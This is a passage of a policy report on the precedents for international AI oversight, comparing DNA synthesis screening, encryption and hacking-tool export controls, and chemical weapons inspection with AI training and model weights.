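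Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers. The bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover all suppliers selling to US customers and subject them to audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

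The manufacturers' support contrasts with the drug industry's resistance to inspection in the 1990s. Responsible suppliers already pay for screening and lose business to competitors that don't, so a universal rule would help them. They also have much less to fear than drug companies did, because screening software can be tested without foreign officials inspecting their laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules could also entrench large companies, which can absorb the expense more easily than small ones.

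### Where screening is incomplete

Many small suppliers still screen inconsistently or not at all. In tests made public in 2024, MIT researchers found that most of the companies they approached shipped material that should have raised questions. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the industry met both goals, a determined buyer might still find a supplier that doesn't screen.

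For that reason, Monrad and colleagues want governments and companies to limit what they disclose so that no one can work out which suppliers are lax. But under a certification scheme, honest researchers need to know which suppliers qualify, and any list of those suppliers also reveals which ones are missing. An AI agency that certified hosting companies or national regulators would face the same problem.

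Benchtop synthesizers could weaken the screening of DNA orders, because a laboratory that owns one no longer has to place an order. The November policy requires new machines to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this does not cover the many machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them, but does not require it, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

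Gronvall also notes that people can obtain or alter pathogens without synthesising DNA from scratch. She regards screening as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that a buyer could split purchases across several suppliers, none of which would see all of them. Church's clearing house would have addressed this. The new reports to the FBI partly address it, but they cover only orders that a supplier's own system has flagged. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part on time.

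### What AI adds

AI strains screening in two ways. Specialised tools can design proteins that do not closely resemble anything on a screening list, and general-purpose chatbots can help people who lack laboratory training.

The main test of the design tools appeared in *Science* in October 2025. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked with DNA suppliers and screening companies. Working only on computers, they generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them. After developers improved the software, the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions judged most likely to keep their harmful function. The team kept the problem confidential until the improvements were in place, much as software companies do with security flaws.

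This shows that screening can adapt, at least when competitors cooperate and the people who find a weakness report it. It does not show how dangerous the missed sequences were, because the team made none of the proteins and many altered versions might not have worked. The altered versions also started from known proteins, which gave the improved software something to compare them with. Much of the same group returned to the problem in July 2026 in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026).

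Proteins designed without a natural model could be harder for DNA synthesis screening to detect. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free automated screening system, predicts that such designs will gradually erode screening, but says it may still keep credible pandemic agents out of most hands for many years. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* gives a more pessimistic forecast, that list-based screening will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time, and recommends building AI into screening systems. Google DeepMind has prototyped a way to mark AI-generated proteins so that suppliers can recognise them (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). This would help with tools whose developers add the mark, but someone could choose an open-weight tool that doesn't add it.

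The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for a virology laboratory procedure, some with a frontier AI model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, for example, the figure for the AI group would be 54%.

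Someone still has to carry out a feasible plan in a laboratory. The institute also reported that novices with access to a chatbot could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed, though this may be because the most determined participants asked more questions. A separate randomised trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory, gave a less alarming result. Among those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

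The two findings are compatible, because AI can improve a beginner's plan without supplying the manual skill to carry it out. But the trial used models that are now more than a year old, and so few people finished that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The Belfer Center still lists laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment among the barriers to misuse. If AI reduces the skill needed, physical controls such as DNA screening will have to stop more of the people who try.

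### What screening cannot do about states

Screening works best against an individual or a small group that has to buy DNA from someone else. A government can make its own DNA, or order a domestic supplier to fill its requests and keep them secret. Mehta and Hopkins note that US intelligence agencies now openly assess that some countries have active offensive biological programmes. No international body can check those assessments by visiting the laboratories, so other governments have to decide whether to believe them.

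The convention might still provide a basis for a universal duty to screen DNA synthesis. Article IV obliges members to take "any necessary measures" to prevent people on their territory from acquiring biological weapons. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that this article may already oblige members to require screening, now that free screening exists. Members could adopt that interpretation without a new treaty, and it would close many of the gaps in screening among private suppliers. Members would still have no way to check what a government's own laboratories were making.

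## Cybersecurity: oversight of tools that can be copied

A DNA supplier can limit access by refusing orders, because customers need a physical product. A hacking tool is a file, so anyone who receives it can copy it for free, and its author cannot recall the copies. The same is true of published model weights, which makes cybersecurity the closest precedent for oversight of open-weight AI.

Governments have twice tried to control security software by restricting exports. The United States restricted encryption exports until 2000, and 41 countries agreed in 2013 to restrict exports of hacking tools. Officials later narrowed the controls in both cases. Most protection today comes instead from companies that fix flaws in their software and from the researchers who report those flaws to them.

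### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. Until the end of 1996 the US government classed most encryption products as munitions. Americans could use any encryption at home, but a company needed a State Department licence to sell these products abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects American ones, advised on the licences.

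The rules depended on the length of the key. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try every possible key, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Export rule | Public break by trying keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | Quick approval for mass-market software from 1992 | 1995, in eight days, on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines |
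| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | Allowed from 1997 if the company promised to build in a way to recover keys | 1998, in 56 hours, on a machine that cost under $250,000 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Allowed in retail products from 2000, after one review | None |

A limit on key length becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, much as a compute threshold does. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take 32 years for breaking a 56-bit key to become as cheap as breaking a 40-bit key had been at the start. The two public breaks came three years apart because the later team spent more and built specialised chips. In this case, the outdated limit hurt the people who obeyed it, leaving foreign customers with encryption that a French researcher could break on borrowed machines.

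Anyone determined to get strong encryption could get it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. The State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing the code for several ciphers, but not of a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's supporters therefore printed its code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit edition abroad, but a free Australian program called Fortify restored 128-bit keys to the export edition.

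The government also tried to offer strong encryption that it could still decrypt. The Clipper chip of 1993 would have given federal agencies a copy of every key, which they could use if they had legal authority. Few people wanted the chip, and in 1994 a researcher found a way to use it while blocking the government's access.

By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping much encryption from foreigners. Online shopping also needed strong encryption. A majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift the controls, and a panel of federal appeals judges had ruled that they violated free speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most of the licensing,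 removed the limit on key length for retail products.

The rules kept doing damage after they ended. Servers and browsers had supported the weak export ciphers so that they could connect to each other, and many operators never disabled the ciphers. In 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that forced a browser and a website to use an export-strength key, which could be broken with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of secure websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's. Researchers found two more attacks on leftover export ciphers within a year.

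The export controls did help the NSA somewhat. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for most of the 1990s the encryption in versions sold abroad was weak. This made ordinary traffic easier for the NSA to read, even if its most careful targets had PGP. Restrictions on open-weight models would probably work the same way, slowing casual users much more than determined ones.

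### Hacking tools on the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among exporting states on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. It has no inspectors. Its members set the lists of controlled goods by consensus, and each decides for itself which sales to approve.

In 2011 Egyptian protesters who broke into the offices of the state security service found an offer to sell FinFisher, a commercial program for spying on people's computers. Similar discoveries in other countries embarrassed the European governments whose companies made such products. In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added items related to "intrusion software" to their list. They defined it as software that gets past a device's defences or monitoring to take data or make the device run someone else's instructions. The new controls covered products for creating, delivering or communicating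 with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers objected that their work fitted this description. Someone who finds a flaw often has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, to convince the manufacturer that the flaw is serious. The manufacturer and the colleagues who help with the analysis may be in other countries. Under the Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015, researchers could have needed a licence to explain a flaw to the one company able to fix it. Google said it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences. The draft drew more than 260 comments, nearly all hostile. That autumn HP withdrew from a contest in Tokyo that paid researchers to demonstrate flaws in phones, because it was unsure how to comply with the rules.

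The United States went back to Wassenaar, and in December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technical knowledge that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the category of products that communicate with intrusion software to products for its command and control, but kept products for creating or delivering it on the list. The exemption depends on what people are doing with the knowledge, since the same knowledge can be used for attack and repair. American rules based on the revised text took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original listing.

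The narrower controls have been useful against companies. A spyware firm has offices, invoices and customers who expect technical support, so officials can refuse it a licence or prosecute it for selling without one. German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher executives in 2023 over a sale to Turkey. But Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its defence ministry approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. Governments license exports according to their own priorities, which may have little to do with human rights.

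Licensing also does not prevent theft. For several years the NSA secretly used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that it had lost control of the tool, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, attackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. An international laboratory that held dangerous model weights would need better security than the NSA had for EternalBlue.

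### Repairing flaws and warning people

WannaCry spread because many computer owners had not installed a fix released two months earlier. Thousands of organisations share the work of finding, fixing and announcing security flaws. This system grew out of an emergency in November 1988, when a graduate student's experimental program copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency had funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University that other institutions could call for help.

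Hundreds of such teams around the world now share warnings and evidence across borders. Most can only advise, but some governments have given national agencies more power over government networks. The US cybersecurity agency, for example, can order civilian federal departments to fix a listed flaw by a deadline, but it can't give the same order to a hospital.

In coordinated disclosure, the usual way to report a flaw, a researcher tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details. Google's research team normally allows 90 days. The deadline pressures companies that would rather ignore the problem, but it has no legal force, and the researcher can't make anyone install the repair. The practice also depends on who receives the report. Since 2021 China has required companies to tell its industry ministry about flaws in their products within 48 hours,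 which gives the state a chance to exploit a flaw before anyone has fixed it. The NSA's long silence about EternalBlue shows that American agencies face the same temptation.

Courts and regulators can make companies pay after a security failure. In 2017 attackers stole the records of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw for which a fix had been available for two months. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million. Software makers have mostly avoided such payments because their contracts disclaim responsibility. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter than most laws. From September 2026 manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and from December 2027 they must supply security updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of global revenue. The act largely exempts free software that nobody sells, so it would do little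 to restrain a volunteer who publishes a tool.

### Police, sanctions and treaties

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, obliges its roughly 80 members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers. Their police must also be able to preserve electronic evidence quickly and answer urgent requests from other members at any hour. The convention makes it a crime to produce or sell hacking tools, but only when the person intends an offence, and it protects authorised testing. This was a workable answer to the Wassenaar problem, twelve years before that problem arose. But proving intent takes an investigation, which usually happens after the harm.

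Neither Russia nor China has joined. Russia instead proposed a United Nations cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and more than sixty states signed in Hanoi the following October. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Its members would have to help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a sentence of four years or more. Human-rights groups and technology companies fear that repressive governments will use this requirement to pursue critics abroad. A state may refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but a government that shelters hackers could also find grounds to refuse.

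Police have learned to work around such refusals. In February 2024 forces from ten countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang, which locked victims' files and demanded payment. They arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. A later American indictment named a Russian as the gang's leader, but he remained out of reach in Russia. LockBit was back online within days, though it had lost many of its partners. Sanctions can freeze a hacker's assets and stop banks from dealing with him, but they have a similar limit. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions when it stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

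Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the trade in commercial hacking tools. More than twenty states endorsed its code of practice in April 2025, promising to use such tools lawfully and to oversee the companies that sell them. The code is voluntary, but its supporters have some leverage over these companies because governments are the industry's main customers and can refuse to buy from a company with a bad record. This leverage does not extend to criminals who download free tools.

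### What cheap AI changed in 2026

AI first helped the people who repair software. Anthropic used its Claude model to scan nearly 6,000 Firefox code files and sent Mozilla, the browser's maker, 112 reports of possible flaws. Mozilla had asked for all of them in bulk, without waiting for Anthropic to check each one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the system the company then built to find flaws with AI itself. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug* reports that Mozilla's monthly count of security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Some of the flaws had been in the browser for 15 years or more.

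Every repair also shows attackers where a flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla has delivered it to users. Few attackers used to have the skill to exploit a flaw during that interval, known as the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could do so. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October for about $1,000 each, and no company hosting it blocked the work.

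The low price excludes more than $100,000 that the researchers spent on preparation and earlier trials. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues show that browser updates are now too infrequent, since both browsers issue them weekly and the model needed less than two days. The researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

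Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks, designed to test defences, with cheap open models or closed ones accessed through illegal resellers. The frameworks search exhaustively, learn from their failures and cost little to run. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

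The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and thought that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive had said that AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two accounts are consistent if attackers were mostly using AI to find forgotten passwords and old, unpatched machines, which are plentiful.

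### The return of the encryption dispute

In December 2026 the NSA was again at the centre of an argument over who should have knowledge about encryption. This time it worried that AI might break the encryption already in use. Most websites and banks still rely on methods that a large quantum computer could break, and they are slowly replacing these with post-quantum methods based on different mathematics.

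At first, AI's new code-breaking ability caused little conflict. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing was about as good as it could be, because the world was still choosing and testing replacements.

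Later discoveries concerned encryption that people depend on. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has since pushed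 back on the reports.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, while officials said there was no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies joined the call (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027.

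Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies, but argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Her company sells encryption products, and the AI companies that quoted her approvingly also have an interest in continuing their research. Her argument is still strong, because it matches what happened to PGP.

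The NSA's case is stronger than it was in the 1990s in two ways. A graduate student could write strong encryption then, but only a few companies now seem to have the models and compute to find these weaknesses, so for now the government can speak to nearly all of them. Delay is also more useful now, because replacement encryption already exists and every month of secrecy lets more organisations install it. Once the methods leak, however, they will be as easy to copy as PGP was. If open models continue to trail closed ones by about half a year in cyber skills, outsiders could start finding the same weaknesses around mid-2027, unless the search takes more compute than they can get. Careful disclosure with a deadline for replacing the old encryption therefore makes more sense than an open-ended halt.

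VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement resembles "a secret regulatory regime". The United States may therefore already have experts who can test a model before release and officials who can block its release, which is part of what proponents want from an AI agency. This arrangement would be hard to make international because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and other governments would doubt that it was telling them about every weakness it knew of.

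### How far distributed oversight adapted

The export controls failed to keep software from people who wanted it. Distributed oversight had a different aim, which was to shorten the time each tool worked once attackers had it. By that measure, it has adapted well in places. Within about a year, Mozilla went from fixing a few dozen security flaws a month to fixing hundreds, without a treaty or a new regulator.

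Elsewhere it has only limited the losses. A browser company can deliver a repair to its users automatically, whereas a water utility may have to shut down equipment to install one. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that critical infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). No international body can compel a utility to prepare, and few national ones can. The NCSC's finding that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw also shows that many organisations hadn't taken them, despite decades of advice.

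Without controlling any chokepoint, an AI agency could require developers to warn the makers of vulnerable software before releasing a model that can exploit it, and could set a common deadline for repairs. The cyber precedent is less useful for judging whether an agency could act before a dangerous model exists, because creating encryption and exploits never required a large data centre. It is also a poor guide to dangers that nobody can fix remotely. Mozilla can send a fix to 200 million computers in a week, but a new vaccine takes months to make and longer to distribute.

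## Chemical weapons and the conditions under which central inspection lasts

A technology can be cheap and still come under central inspection. Biology and cybersecurity both involve cheap tools that many people can use, and neither has an international inspectorate. Chemistry is just as widespread, but since 1997 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has checked that states don't make or keep chemical weapons. These weapons were already old technology when states set up the OPCW, since armies were firing mustard gas at each other in 1917.

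Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed all of them by July 2023, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). They had also destroyed or converted all 97 weapons factories they had declared. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

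### How the OPCW inspects an ordinary industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made or held for use as a weapon, including common ones such as chlorine. Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must report.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could help someone make a weapon but that industry uses in modest amounts. A site must report them above a threshold that ranges from one kilogram to one tonne, depending on the chemical. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics. The reporting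 threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals must also report, because some of them could switch to making weapons.

Each government collects the figures and sends them to the OPCW in The Hague. Britain's come from companies, universities and public bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Governments report past activities within 90 days of the end of the year, and planned work with scheduled chemicals before the year begins. An AI licensing agency would want similar advance notice of training runs. For 2024, 21 of the 90 states with past activities to declare missed the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

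Inspectors then visit some of the sites. They tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, and can take samples to check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. A company may hide formulas and equipment unrelated to the check. By August 2025 inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries. The budget in OPCW (2025) provides for 210 visits in 2026 and 241 in 2027. According to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), 241 was the usual number before the pandemic.

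Members have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites in recent years. If inspectors chose among them at random, 210 visits a year would give each site a 4% chance of a visit in a given year and a 35% chance over ten years. In practice they visit the riskiest sites more often and the rest less often. This coverage would be nearly useless against someone who needed only a small laboratory. It works better against a government that wants an arsenal, because making one takes tonnes of chemicals and years of work by many people, any of whom might reveal the program.

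A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory at short notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. Yet no member has ever requested one. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

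### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after rockets carrying sarin had killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified their destruction. But inspectors could never confirm that Syria had declared everything. Syria amended its declaration 20 times under their questioning. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the inspectors had raised were still unresolved.

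The attacks also continued. OPCW investigators identified 20 likely or confirmed uses of chemical weapons in Syria: three with sarin, three with mustard gas and 14 with chlorine. Inspectors did not count chlorine, which is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories everywhere depend on it.

Those investigators had no authority to name the attacker. The UN Security Council created a joint body with that power in 2015, but Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal two years later. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria. The measure passed because such decisions need only a two-thirds majority and no country has a veto. Its new team found reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one in Douma that killed 43 people. Members suspended Syria's voting rights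 in April 2021 (FDD, 2025).

None of these measures uncovered the hidden weapons, which inspectors reached only after Syria's new government let them in. OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been part of the programme and that inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025. In May 2026 they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Members restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026), and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). For a decade the OPCW had good reason to think that Syria was lying but could not find what it was hiding. AI inspectors could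 end up in the same position if a state's chip records were inconsistent and they did not know where to look for the missing data centre.

Russia's case exposed a different weakness, which is that a state can leave weapons out of its declaration. Soviet chemists had secretly developed a family of nerve agents known as Novichok, which Russia never declared. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the nearly 40,000 tonnes of weapons it had declared. Six months later, someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In 2020 laboratories found a similar poison in samples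 from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

The OPCW's members responded in 2019 by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules since the convention took effect 22 years earlier. In 2023, Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. But no member requested a challenge inspection in Russia, and routine factory visits are very unlikely to find the few grams an assassin needs.

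### When inspectors see too little or too much

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer a theory of why states can agree to inspect some technologies and not others. In their theory, agreement depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely the technology is used. If a weapons plant looks like an ordinary factory, inspectors have to go inside and look closely. If the same technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. When both are true, any inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat would reveal too much for states to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

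They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies. Five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. They found only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Rockets show that a technology near the dead zone can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans could now tell them apart from a distance, so they stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

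Satellites became harder to control over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. By the late 1970s, the American and Soviet armed forces both relied on satellites for many tasks. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to offer a way to prove this, and the talks failed.

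Civilian chemical plants are hard to tell from weapons plants, and chemicals are used throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe argue that an inspectorate, the OPCW, was still possible because chemical weapons have a narrow military role. An inspector in a pesticide factory learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or submarines. The secrets at risk were mainly commercial, and industry lobbied for limits on inspection to protect them.

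Falling costs matter in this theory because people find more uses for a technology as it gets cheaper. Inspectors may still find every site, but each visit exposes more unrelated business and military work, so governments become less willing to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone for this reason, and because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what they possess, but admit that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

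That forecast is more convincing for military AI systems than for frontier training. An inspector who only needs to know how much compute a data centre used does not have to read any code. Vaynman and Volpe also left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so they did not test controls on chips. They point out that including such technologies would have supported their theory, since no agreements limit them, but states also had little to gain from limiting most of them. They also interpret the evidence on biology in their theory's favour, counting both the lack of agreements in the dead zone and the weakness of the one agreement there as support.

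### AI beside the four precedents

The table compares AI with the earlier technologies on six points. It separates training from finished weights because an agency would be much more likely to control one than the other.

| | Uranium enrichment | Biology | Cyber tools | Chemicals | AI training runs | AI weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a countable quantity? | Yes, kilograms of uranium | No, germs multiply | No | Yes, tonnes of listed chemicals | Yes, FLOP, but its meaning changes | No |
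| Are the sites visible? | Large plants only | Rarely | No | Large plants only | At the frontier | Only for very heavy use |
| How many suppliers? | Few | Many laboratories, fewer DNA companies | Very many | Thousands of plants | Few for advanced chips | Few developers, then anyone with a copy |
| Can private groups do it alone? | No | Possibly, with skill | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | Large companies only | Yes |
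| Can it be copied? | Designs, but not uranium | Yes | Yes | Recipes, but not chemicals | Methods, but not compute | Yes |
| Can defence keep up? | Poorly | Slowly | Often, if users install fixes | Partly, with masks and antidotes | Testers can prepare before release | Depends on the danger |

The FLOP in a training run can be counted, but the count is a worse guide to danger than a weight of uranium, because the FLOP needed for a given AI ability may fall about tenfold a year, while the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb is physically fixed. Inspectors also could not use material accountancy, because computation leaves no material to measure.

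Frontier training runs are visible because they need tens of megawatts or more, and only a few companies can supply the chips. The chip suppliers' customers and the AI developers are mostly private. Acton describes nuclear power as a military technology that later acquired peaceful uses, with governments involved from the start, but an AI agency would have to impose itself on a large commercial industry. At the frontier, though, it would be dealing with big firms, because a small group cannot pay for such a run.

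A rival can copy a developer's methods but still has to supply its own compute. Nuclear suppliers have kept even the methods secret from customers. Acton reports that American and French enrichment plants run Urenco's centrifuges under "black box" terms, which prevent the operators from learning the classified design. An AI company that sells answers while keeping its weights private has a similar arrangement, although it is less secure because others can train their own models on those answers, which is called distillation. Defenders also have an advantage before a model is released, because testers have time to find out what it can do and warn the people it could harm.

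That advantage largely disappears once the weights are public. An agency would learn very little from counting copies, since one file can run on any number of machines. Few developers can train a leading open model, but everyone who downloads it becomes a possible supplier. Private groups can run or modify it without help, and an inspector would notice only very heavy use. Defenders are more likely to keep up if the model helps hackers than if it helps someone make a biological virus.

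### What a central inspectorate needs

Enrichment and chemicals have inspectorates, and three rows of the table distinguish them from biology and cyber tools, which do not. Inspectors can measure quantities of uranium and chemicals, nobody can copy these materials, and processing them on a large scale takes a plant that outsiders can see.

These properties matter because inspectors always miss something. Inspection can still prevent a catastrophe if anything small enough to escape notice is too small to cause one. Chemical weapons meet this condition. A few hidden grams of nerve agent can kill people, as they did in Salisbury, but an army needs tonnes. By contrast, a hidden vial of a contagious virus can start an epidemic, and one stolen AI model can be copied a million times. AI training meets the condition only while producing a dangerous ability takes a large training run. Published weights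 fail it, except for harms that need huge numbers of copies running at once.

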